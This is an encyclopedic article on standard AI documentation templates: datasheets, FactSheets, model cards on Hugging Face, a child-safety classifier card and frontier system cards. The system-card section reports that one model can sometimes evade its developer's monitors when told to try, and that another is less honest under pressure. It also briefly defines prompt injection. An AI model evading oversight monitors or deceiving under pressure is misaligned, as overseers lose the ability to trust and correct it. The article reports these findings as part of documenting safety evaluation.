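# Standard documentation templates for the risks of AI models and systems

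## What documentation templates record and what reuse means

AI documentation templates are standard forms for recording what a product is for, how it was tested and what could go wrong with it. The best known is the model card, a short, structured document about one trained model. Other forms cover the data behind a model, the finished product, or how a particular use of it could affect people. Researchers at Google, Microsoft, IBM and several universities proposed three influential forms in 2018, and AI companies, governments and standards bodies have since written many more. Designers hope each form will work for more than one product, and a single model used in two very different settings is a good test of whether it does.

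On 17 December 2025 GitHub (2025) made GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, generally available in Copilot, its tool for writing software. Three weeks later OpenAI (2026) launched a set of hospital products that run on "GPT-5.2 models". Early customers included AdventHealth, Cedars-Sinai and Boston Children's Hospital. OpenAI describes the models in its hospital chat product as built for healthcare, so they may not be identical to the one in Copilot. But companies that write hospital software can build on GPT-5.2 directly, through OpenAI's programming interface.

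Judging by what GitHub tells its customers, buyers of coding tools want to know whether a model can finish a long job, how many steps it needs, what it costs and whether an administrator can control access. When GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, arrived in Copilot in September 2026, GitHub (2026) advertised strong results on long coding tasks, fewer steps than earlier OpenAI models and usage-based pricing.

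A hospital buying an AI product needs information that a programmer choosing a coding assistant could mostly skip. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), from a coalition of US healthcare organisations, lists 101 questions to settle before a purchase. They cover whether the vendor trained the model on patient records, whether it performs worse for some races, ages or income groups, what clinical studies support it, whether it makes any diagnostic decision without a human, and who is liable if it recommends something harmful. OpenAI has answers to some of the guide's questions. More than 260 physicians reviewed over 600,000 model outputs, customers can keep audit logs, and OpenAI does not train its models on what hospitals enter.

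### Four things to describe

A documentation template is a fixed set of headings or questions that someone fills in for each product or use. Each heading or question is a field, such as "intended use" or "training data". Templates differ first in what they describe. The table lists the four main possibilities, with a question a hospital might ask about each.

| What the template describes | Usual form | Who usually fills it in | A hospital's question |
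|---|---|---|---|
| A dataset | Datasheet | The people who assembled the data | Whose records are these, and did they consent? |
| A model | Model card | The model's developer | How much do error rates differ between groups? |
| A system | System card or FactSheet | The company that supplies the product | Where does the patient data go? |
| A particular use | Impact assessment | The organisation that uses the product | Does a doctor check each recommendation? |

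An AI model is the trained component alone. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, limits the term to the model's architecture and parameters, excluding even a filter that screens the model's output. An AI system is the working product, made up of one or more models together with their filters, tools, data connections and interface. Copilot and ChatGPT for Healthcare are both systems. People often say "model" when they mean "system", and AI companies often publish a "system card" that is mainly about a model.

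The provider is the organisation that develops a model or system and supplies it to others, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or a ministry. The deployment context covers where the system is used, who uses it, whom it is used on and which rules apply. Some facts exist only for a specific deployment context. For example, the Health Sector Coordinating Council grades AI products by what happens when they fail. Software that advises a clinician who makes the final decision is an example of "medium" impact, while software that diagnoses patients with no physician review is "critical". Both products could use the same model, so details about its training would not show which grade applies.

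### Datasheets, FactSheets and model cards

The idea of a standard form for AI came from electronics. Every capacitor comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, because a small imperfection that is harmless in one circuit can cause serious problems in another. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first posted in March 2018, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed a similar document for the data that developers use to train and test models. Their questions cover the life of a dataset, including why its creators made it, how they collected and cleaned the data, and who maintains it. When they tried the questions out on product teams at two large US technology companies, they found that teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in a separate section, so they moved those questions into the other sections. They also reworded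 questions that invited a simple yes or no.

In August 2018 a group at IBM proposed a FactSheet for each AI service. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) is modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document widely used in telecommunications and transport in which a manufacturer vouches, usually on the strength of its own tests, that a product meets a standard. The FactSheet covers the whole service because a service can contain several models. Translating speech into another language, for example, requires speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis. The paper notes that a service can be unsafe even if all its components are safe, and that careful design can sometimes make a service safe despite unsafe components. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) addresses the level between data and service. It proposes a one- or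 two-page record of a single model, including its intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. The field on uses to avoid draws on the warning labels on food and toys.

These templates are still recommended. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations not to admit any training dataset to their registries without a datasheet.

### Who reads them, and what a standard form is supposed to achieve

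Mitchell and colleagues had a long list of readers in mind. Engineers would check whether a model suited their product, organisations would decide whether to adopt it, and policymakers would learn how it might fail. People on the receiving end of its decisions could use the card "to pursue remedies". That is a lot to ask of two pages. A public body buying AI, for instance, may care more about where the tool will run and whether its own staff can maintain it, two of the points in the Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask*. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that no single report can satisfy everyone, since some readers want to know about the model, others about the system and others about the company. Benchmark scores that help a researcher or a customer, they write, are unlikely to mean much to an investor or a policymaker.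 (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes disclosure recommendations of its own, and Allison-Hope consults for it, but the point stands without them.)

Providers write most of these documents, so the people who know most about a particular use often have no part in writing the one that comes with the product. AI Usage Cards' *AI Documentation Frameworks Compared* covers ten kinds of form and presents the site's own, on which researchers record how they used AI in a study, as the only one that a user fills in. This is partly advertising, and the list omits impact assessments, which deployers commonly complete.

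The case for a standard form rests on comparison, cost and accountability. Most simply, a buyer can compare two models if every provider reports the same measurements under the same headings. Arnold and colleagues went further and wanted the measurements fixed in advance, because suppliers who choose their own tests may pick ones that make their products look good. They also worried about what economists call a market for lemons, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad and sellers of good ones go unrewarded.

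There is little evidence about how much work standard documentation takes or saves. Amironesei and Dunietz report "strong indications" from stakeholders, mostly in industry, that it would take less time, effort and expertise to write and to read, but this is an expectation and they give no figures. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet always takes time to write and can expose a company to legal risk, though it may save its writers from answering the same questions repeatedly.

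Accountability depends on a record of which risks a company accepted and why, because outsiders can then examine the decision and hold someone responsible for it. But as Amironesei and Dunietz note, details that help a customer judge a model can also help an attacker.

### What happens without a standard

In March 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) looked at how AI companies were filling in their cards. The companies often cited the paper by Mitchell and colleagues as their template, but their documents had little else in common, according to NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024). Google's card for PaLM 2, the language model behind its Bard chatbot, covered intended uses and known limitations but gave little detail about training data, and Google had published no card for Bard itself. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its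 training method and how its dataset was built. The BigScience project published its model BLOOMZ with a concise model card, a separate card for the training data and a technical paper.

Meta's model cards for LLaMA and LLaMA 2 both describe training data, but only the first lets a reader work out what the model learned from. The LLaMA card breaks the data down by source, including the 4.5% that came from GitHub. The LLaMA 2 card, published a few months later, discloses only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources" that excludes data from Meta's own products.

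NTIA concluded that such differences "frustrate meaningful comparison" of models and systems. When information is missing, readers also cannot tell whether the provider withheld it, the provider did not know it, or the question did not apply. NTIA relied on public comments and a handful of examples from 2023, so it did not measure how common the problem was. But the examples include some of that year's most prominent models, and they are enough to show that a shared list of headings does not produce comparable documents when each author decides how much to write under them. Many commenters wanted firmer standards, and some wanted governments to help set them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, complained instead that long model cards and system cards "are not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities". A stricter standard would not necessarily fix that,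 and could make the cards even longer.

### Reusing the form and reusing the content

"Reuse" can mean two things here, and each has different problems. Reuse of form means using the same template for another product. For example, GitHub and a hospital software company could both fill in a model card with the same headings. Reuse of content means copying text or results from one product's document into another's. The hospital software company could, for instance, copy the description of GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's card into its own.

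Reusing a template's headings fails when they leave out what matters about the new product. Gebru and colleagues wrote that there is no "one-size-fits-all" approach to datasheets. For example, users of a text dataset may need to know the native language of the people who labelled it, a question that would be pointless for satellite images. They advised people writing datasheets to adapt the questions to their field and drop those that did not apply. This is sensible for a single dataset, but each change moves the datasheet further from the standard and makes it harder to compare with others. One compromise is a profile, a set of additions that adapts a general template to one sector, kind of model or level of risk and leaves the common core unchanged.

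Reusing content saves more work but carries more risk. Arnold and colleagues at IBM envisioned suppliers passing FactSheets along a chain, where whoever builds a service from other companies' models attaches the FactSheets for those models and adds whatever is new. This works well for facts that stay the same wherever the model is used, such as the name of GPT-5.2's developer and its release date. Test results are harder to reuse. A score on programming problems is no evidence of how well a model handles discharge summaries, and even a good medical score for the model alone does not cover a product that adds its own search engine, instructions and filters. The IBM group itself argued that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, so somebody has to test the assembled service again.

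The two groups also disagreed about the purpose of filling in a form. Arnold and colleagues hoped that software would eventually complete almost the whole FactSheet while engineers built the service. Gebru and colleagues opposed automation because they wanted the people who create a dataset to reflect and perhaps change their plans. Copying a correct answer from last year's version is efficient if the document is chiefly a record, but defeats the purpose if the document is chiefly an exercise in reflection. A template designer who wants both a record and reflection has to decide which fields people may copy and which they must write anew.

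### Three limits on reuse

Templates are limited partly by the kind of system they were designed for. A template for a model that sorts photographs has no natural place to describe a product that browses the web, runs code and calls other models, and a single accuracy figure would describe such a product poorly.

Some questions about risk depend on where a system is deployed. A hospital must ask about patient privacy, clinical evidence and liability because of its patients and the laws that govern it. A provider can anticipate some of these questions, as OpenAI did, but it cannot know how a given ward will use the product or who will be on shift to notice a mistake.

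The remaining limit is how often documents are updated. Every document needs an update trigger, an event that obliges someone to revise it, such as a new version or a changed purpose. Arnold and colleagues wanted every change to a service to prompt a new version of its FactSheet, with old versions preserved. The Health Sector Coordinating Council offers hospitals sample contract terms that require a vendor to update its test documentation with each version of the model. Such rules are easy to follow when versions are rare. For data that changes constantly, Gebru and colleagues thought the questions would have to change, so that a datasheet might give the number of records arriving per second instead of a total. Models now change quickly too. GitHub published *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex* (2026) on 1 May, less than five months after GPT-5.2 became generally available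 in Copilot, and instructed customers to move their work to other models.

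## Model cards: the 2019 template and its use on Hugging Face

Mitchell and colleagues had much narrower models than GPT-5.2 in mind. Their paper, presented at a conference in January 2019, includes example cards for a model that detects smiles in photographs and a model that scores comments for "toxicity". Researchers had recently shown that commercial computer vision systems were less accurate for some groups, such as darker-skinned women, and buyers could learn little about this from the documentation. So the template centred on reporting test results separately for each group. Its designers thought it could describe any trained model.

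### The nine sections

The table lists the template's nine sections, with the matching entry from the smile detector's card.

| Section | What the developer should report | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method, licence, contact address | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, a convolutional neural network |
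| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Cartoon smiles, picture descriptions for blind people, finding smiling photos; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that could affect performance, and which of them the tests cover | Eight possible factors, of which the tests cover age and gender |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
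| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, any preparation | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same detail if possible, otherwise at least the mix of groups | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates by age, by gender and by both together |
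| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and who might suffer them, safeguards | The photographs show public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the tests | No results by race or skin type, and only two genders |

The "Model details" section includes the model's date and version number. Readers can use the date to work out which techniques and data the developer could have used, and the version number to match a known bug to the right release. Mitchell and colleagues did not expect companies to disclose proprietary training methods.

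The "Factors" section is one of the template's better ideas because it shows readers what the developer suspected could affect performance but did not test. The developer lists the factors that could plausibly matter, including the camera and lighting as well as the people in the picture, then lists the factors the tests covered and explains any difference.

The right metric depends on whose interests are at stake. The operator of a surveillance system wants it to miss few suspects, while the people under surveillance want few false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues recommended publishing all the error rates and explaining which ones the developer had prioritised. They also wanted developers to test on both typical and hard cases. For a model meant for a workplace with a fairly uniform staff, that might mean adding a second test set with children, elderly people and outsiders.

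"Model Cards for Model Reporting" describes a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to explain why results should cover combinations of factors. The judges reasoned that the company employed many women and many Black people, so it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men. Separate figures for women and for Black employees would have hidden the problem.

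### The smile detector's results

A smile detector can see a smile that is not there, which is a false positive, or miss one that is, which is a false negative. The card gives four error rates:

- The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling.
- The false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it labels as not smiling.
- The false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong.
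- The false omission rate is the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

The model gives each photograph a score, and a score above 0.5 counts as a smile. At that threshold, all four error rates are between 4% and 14% overall, but Mitchell and colleagues found differences when they broke the results down by group. The false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for any other group, so the model is unusually likely to be wrong when it classifies an older man as smiling. The false negative rate is higher for men as a whole, which means that the model misses more of their smiles.

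Based on these results, Mitchell and colleagues suggest training the model on more photographs of older men. They warn that the model may not suit a diverse audience, and recommend it mainly where finding smiles matters more than ruling them out, as in an app that picks out "fun moments". The results also help assess fairness, because some common definitions of fairness are based on error rates. For example, a model satisfies a standard called equality of opportunity if its false negative rate is the same for every group.

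The example card works because the smile detector does one thing. Nearly every photograph has a right answer, the only possible errors are false positives and false negatives, and the people whom the model might treat unequally are the people in the photographs. CelebA already had labels for age and gender, which annotators had assigned by appearance, so breaking down the results by those factors required no new data. It had no labels for skin type, so the card has no results for that factor, which had caused so much concern about commercial products.

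The toxicity card reports results separately for terms such as "gay" and "lesbian". The testers inserted each term into toxic and harmless template sentences and measured how well the model distinguished the two kinds. Version 1 did badly on several terms, while version 5 treated them much more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that every new release needs an updated card.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, which is the format's main weakness. It described standards strict enough to prevent misleading results as unlikely in the near term, and called for outside audits as well.

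### The template on Hugging Face

The template reached most developers through Hugging Face, a company whose popular website, the Hub, lets anyone publish or download AI models. Mitchell later joined the company. In *Model Card Guidebook*, Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell (2022) released an updated template, an annotated copy that explains how to fill it in, and a tool for writing cards without programming.

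On the Hub, a model card is a text file named README.md, stored with the model. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes two parts, a block of metadata in YAML, a simple format for labelled values, and a page of prose below it. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* gives the example of camembert-base, whose three metadata entries are "fr" for the language, "mit" for the licence and "oscar" for the dataset. The Hub uses these to list the model as a French one, under the MIT licence, trained on the Oscar dataset. Visitors can filter models by such labels.

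The metadata can also hold tags, metrics and test results. Developers describe intended uses and limitations in prose, at whatever length they choose. The Hub has therefore standardised the parts of the card that help people find a model much more than the parts about risk. For example, a visitor can search for French models with a permissive licence, but not for models that developers have tested on older men.

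Hugging Face recommends far more than it requires. It advises developers to describe limitations, biases and ethical considerations, and a button on the site fills an empty card with the template's headings and placeholder text. The firmer rules are about format. In the September 2026 wording quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Model Card Guidelines*, a developer with a custom licence enters "other" and adds the licence's name and a link to it. Test results are optional, and developers "can" enter them in the metadata. In 2022 most developers published models without a card, which Hugging Face allowed.

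### What developers filled in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) provides the best count of the model cards developers actually wrote. It examined the Hugging Face Hub as it stood on 1 October 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Hub held 74,970 models from 20,455 accounts, and 32,111 of the models (42.8%) had a card, although the paper's text also gives the share as 44.2%. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

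The researchers used software to identify each card's sections by searching for keywords. A mention of CO2, for instance, counted as a section on environmental impact. This method can detect whether a developer mentioned a subject, but not whether the text was accurate or useful.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
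| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had made the model, and far fewer described how well it worked or where it failed. This may be partly because limitations and uses are hard to write about. Participants in an earlier Hugging Face user study found those sections the hardest. The imbalance was also growing, as the share of cards with a training section was rising by 0.2% a week while the shares for most other sections were falling.

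The environmental impact section, which is not in the 2019 template, was the rarest but was becoming more common. Of the 639 examples, 542 came from AutoNLP and AutoTrain, tools that build a model and write part of its card. Arnold and colleagues at IBM had hoped for this kind of automation. It works well for quantities that software can measure, such as emissions from a training run, but a model's limitations are much harder to document this way.

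Even a section that the software counted as present could contain little. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections (about 4% of all cards) discussed actual results, usually as averages over a whole test set. Mitchell and colleagues had built their template around results for separate groups, which were almost absent from cards on the Hub.

Many of the warnings were generic too. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production". A disclaimer may protect the developer, but it doesn't help the user understand how the model is likely to fail. Other developers reused content from an earlier model. One typical card included a warning that its model might have the same biases as BERT, the older language model it was built on. That warning is reasonable, but the developer could write it without testing the new model.

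More recent evidence is limited. The 2022 sample is equivalent to less than 4% of the more than two million models the Hub now hosts. In *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied 240 projects from Hugging Face, GitHub and Kaggle, deliberately choosing popular ones that had been active in the year before July 2025. They describe much the same imbalance, with too much about performance and too little about risk, maintenance and accountability. However, their aim was to design a new template, with 217 possible entries, rather than to repeat the earlier count, and a single person classified the contents. Their work suggests that the imbalance has lasted, but it doesn't show how common it is across the Hub.

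### The download experiment

Liang and colleagues also tried to find out whether a good card makes a difference. They picked 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each, averaging about 600 words and 40 minutes of work, and the team added the cards in two batches in November 2022. They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group. The estimated effect is the change in the first group minus the change in the control group:

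effect = (downloads after − downloads before, with new cards) − (downloads after − downloads before, control)

In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the control group, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, of only 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving, on 24 November, fell within three weeks of both uploads, and the control models went through the same holiday.

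Even a large and reliable rise in downloads would not show that anyone understood the risks better. A longer card might attract users because it makes a model look professional or explains how to run it, and someone can download a model without reading about its limitations. An effective warning could even reduce downloads, because people with unsuitable projects would look elsewhere. A better experiment would show people models with and without cards and test whether the cards helped them choose more suitable models or predict where a model would fail. Mitchell and colleagues had suggested future research into how different readers interpret and use the cards.

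### A child-safety card from 2026

A recent card comes much closer to the original idea than most on the Hub. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. Online platforms can recognise known abuse images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of them, but this does not work for new images. A classifier estimates whether a new image is likely to show abuse. OpenAI offers this one free to organisations it has vetted.

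The card has sections on architecture, data, training, intended uses and known limitations, as in the 2019 template, and one on "demographic performance". The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of child sexual abuse material, gave OpenAI controlled access to images from past cases. OpenAI used them for training and for a test set that almost nobody else could legally assemble.

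The classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images in which the child was tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), including Mitchell, wrote that Black children could be less protected than others if the test images are representative. They argued that OpenAI deserved credit for publishing the gap and should now investigate and reduce it. Nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their makers publish no model cards.

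Seven months earlier, *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) had explained why the field lagged behind. Fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse material existed, so their makers had little competitive reason to publish results, and no company wanted to be the first to admit its errors. Some also feared that offenders would exploit published weaknesses. François and colleagues replied that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that platforms that know about them can add other safeguards, such as sending the kinds of image a classifier handles badly to a human reviewer.

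They asked for separate results on photographs and AI-generated images, and for error rates by skin tone, gender, age and region. OpenAI supplied much of this. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card covers both kinds of image and reports results by age, race and sex. The card also reports that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

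The card also explains why a classifier's flags can be far less reliable in practice than in testing, which matters to anyone hiring reviewers. Suppose a hypothetical classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. If half the images in a test set show abuse, about 99% of its flags would be correct. On a platform where one upload in 10,000 shows abuse, fewer than 1% would be correct, because innocent images vastly outnumber abuse images.

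OpenAI therefore tested the classifier on real uploads too. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Three companies also tried it, but their results are hard to compare because they measure different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which measures how often flags are right. SafetyKit reported that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which measures how many cases it finds. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a share that depends partly on the company's own rules.

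The people praising the card have some stake in it. François heads ROOST, a non-profit that provides review software and that OpenAI chose as a launch partner, and Mitchell helped invent the format. OpenAI also produced the results itself, and has called for shared, independent tests. But a company that only wanted good publicity would probably not have published the 61.3% figure, and platforms can use it now.

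### Fields that lose their meaning for general-purpose models

OpenAI could follow the 2019 template for this classifier because, like the smile detector, it performs one task on one kind of input. The template is much harder to apply to GPT-5.2, which programmers use in Copilot and hospitals use for clinical work.

The "Model details" section still applies almost unchanged, since every model has a developer, a date and a version. The "Training data" section also still applies, although it is far harder to work out the mix of groups in a vast collection of text than to count faces in CelebA.

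For a general-purpose model, the "intended use" entry becomes vague. Mitchell and colleagues let developers define the purpose as broadly as they liked, so "helping people with text and code" would be valid but would rule out almost nothing. The list of uses to avoid also changes. One of the original examples warned against using a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or parts of words), which describes a limit on where the model works. For a general-purpose model, the natural entries are rules for users, such as a ban on writing malware, which the model may be perfectly able to write.

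The "Metrics" section is the hardest to complete for a general-purpose model. A false negative rate requires a question with a right answer, and a doctor's request for a draft letter to a patient has neither a right answer nor a decision threshold. Developers can measure error rates on a specific task, such as checking whether a patient's record mentions an allergy, but the results describe only that task, and developers cannot test every task that customers will think of. The "Evaluation data" section has the same problem, because test data should represent typical use, and a model that both debugs software and summarises medical notes has no typical use.

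It is less clear which people "Factors" should cover for a language model. In a photograph, the relevant people are those in the picture, but with a language model they could be the people typing, the people the text is about or the speakers of a particular language. In Copilot, the programming language may matter more than any of these groups. The toxicity card suggests a partial solution. Testers can give a general-purpose model two patient notes that differ only in the patient's ethnicity and compare the advice. This tests for unequal treatment, but again only on the task that the testers picked.

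One question under "Ethical considerations" is whether the model is meant to inform decisions about matters such as health or safety, or could be used that way. A developer of a smile detector has to think about the answer, but the question is uninformative for a general-purpose model such as GPT-5.2 because the answer is always yes.

Google's *Model Cards* now describes the format as flexible and not "one-size-fits-all", and that flexibility makes cards harder to compare. For their general-purpose models, AI companies have mostly turned to long safety reports organised largely around dangerous abilities and safeguards. Those reports cannot fill in the missing fields either, because the answers depend on how customers use the model. A hospital that uses GPT-5.2 to look for allergies knows the task, the patients and the finished product. It could measure false negatives for each group of patients,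 much as Mitchell and colleagues did for a smile detector, but OpenAI could not do this without the hospital's help.

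## System cards: how frontier AI companies document each release

OpenAI and Anthropic call the long safety reports on their general-purpose models "system cards". The term originally referred to guides for ordinary users that had little to do with safety testing. In February 2022, Meta published a prototype system card explaining step by step how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. Several models contribute to each ranking, so a model card for any one of them would have explained little. By mid-2023, Meta had published 22 such system cards for Facebook and Instagram.

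OpenAI borrowed the idea for another kind of document. Its April 2022 report on the image generator DALL·E 2 cited both model cards and system cards as inspirations, and in March 2023 it published a "GPT-4 System Card". Much of that card describes harmful things that testers had gotten the model to do. The word "system" made some sense because OpenAI also covered safeguards outside the model, such as usage rules and monitoring for abuse. Anthropic published "model cards" for its Claude models until February 2025, when it switched to "system card" with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google kept "model card" for its Gemini models. Readers can therefore no longer tell from the name whether a document covers a bare model, a finished product or something in between.

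Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same trained model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos blocks less and is available only to vetted customers.

Products differ in their instructions as well as their safeguards. Anthropic also tested the model on claude.ai, its own chat service, where it adds safety instructions to every conversation, and found that these instructions improved how the model handled harmful requests. Neither set of results would necessarily apply to hospital software with its own instructions.

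### Two cards from the same week

Anthropic published that card on 1 September 2026. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later, so the two documents are easy to compare.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More than 70 pages | More than 200 pages |
| Main headings | Model safety, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment, monitorability, preparedness | Responsible Scaling Policy, cyber, safeguards, agentic safety, alignment, model welfare, capabilities |
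| Most serious risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves AI | Biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, misaligned behaviour, with cyberattacks in a separate section |
| What the company tested | Often the model without the product's outer safeguards | Mythos to measure ability, Fable to measure what most users get |
| Named outside testers | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Gray Swan | METR, among others, though Anthropic ran most tests itself |
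| Space for healthcare ability | About two pages | About two pages |

For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, Google instead published a short model card and put its assessment of the most severe risks in a separate report.

Both September cards include unfavourable results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to try. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain. These findings are much more specific than the disclaimers common on Hugging Face.

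The cards are less useful to a hospital. Both report results on HealthBench, which grades a model's answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors. On 22 September, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench figures because it had misconfigured the original tests. The incorrect scores had been published for 19 days by then, so buyers may have copied them into purchasing documents.

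### Risk ratings with different definitions

The most serious part of each card compares the model with the company's own thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has "High" and "Critical" levels. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

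Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model with CB-1 abilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and acknowledged some uncertainty about whether it fell short of CB-2.

Ratings like these are hard to compare, as both companies' next releases showed. Anthropic released its new models on 9 November, announcing them in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for AI self-improvement, the first time it had publicly released a model with that rating. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the corresponding threshold in its own policy.

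In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews these cards, disagreed with Anthropic's decision, citing an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Even a reader who accepts both companies' ratings can't tell whether OpenAI's model is better at AI research or its threshold is lower. Mowshowitz also wanted Anthropic to specify what test results would have triggered the CB-2 threshold. Without that, outsiders who check the scores still can't check how Anthropic got from them to the rating.

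Reusing the form works better within a company. Anthropic kept its main safety topics in the same order in the 5.1 and 5.2 cards, according to the section numbers in Mowshowitz's review, so a regular reader knows where to look. OpenAI reorganised its card between September and November. Its assessment of dangerous capabilities moved from section 10 of the GPT-6 Astra card to section 2 of the GPT-6.2 card, according to the numbering in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This probably helps readers, who no longer have to go through 70 pages to reach it, but it makes the two cards harder to compare.

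### Different tests, and the same test under different conditions

*Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards containing about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. The cards varied in whether they concentrated on capabilities or safety, and they reported anywhere from a handful to dozens of numerical tests.

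Their main complaint is that AI companies often run different tests, and may run the same test under different conditions. In the September releases, the companies' safety tests differed more than their ability tests did. Anthropic's card and OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* share several tests, including ExploitBench for cyberattacks and OSWorld 2.0 for operating a computer, which gives customers a starting point for comparing practical skills.

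The alignment tests, which look for deception and other behaviour nobody asked for, have much less in common. OpenAI tests whether its model heeds warnings and whether it misleads users when its search tool is broken. Anthropic relies heavily on an automated audit of the model's behaviour. Both companies mainly compare a new model with their own earlier ones, which doesn't help a buyer choose between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as slightly worse aligned than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5.

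Test conditions can affect a score as much as differences between models do. A company has to choose how long the model may think, which tools it can use, which problems to include and how many attempts to allow. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. With one attempt per problem, the company would report a score of about 50%. With five independent attempts, counting any success, it would report about 97%, because the chance of failing all five times is only 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Both scores would be accurate, but a reader who saw only the name of the test would wrongly conclude that they came from models of different ability.

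Anthropic acknowledges that it takes most of its figures for rival models from the rivals' own publications or public leaderboards, so numbers in the same table may come from tests run differently. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across its system cards, because its tests, grading and policies keep changing. It has also dropped two tests of how well models resist prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads), because recent models had become too good at them.

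This last problem has no solution without drawbacks. If every company had to run a fixed list of tests, the results would be comparable but soon uninformative, because all the leading models would score near the maximum. Campsie and colleagues accept that a company may need its own test for a risk that existing tests miss. They tried condensing the evidence about each model onto a card the size of a Pokémon card. Such a card might help a general reader, but it can't include test conditions that a company never published.

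### Evaluation Cards

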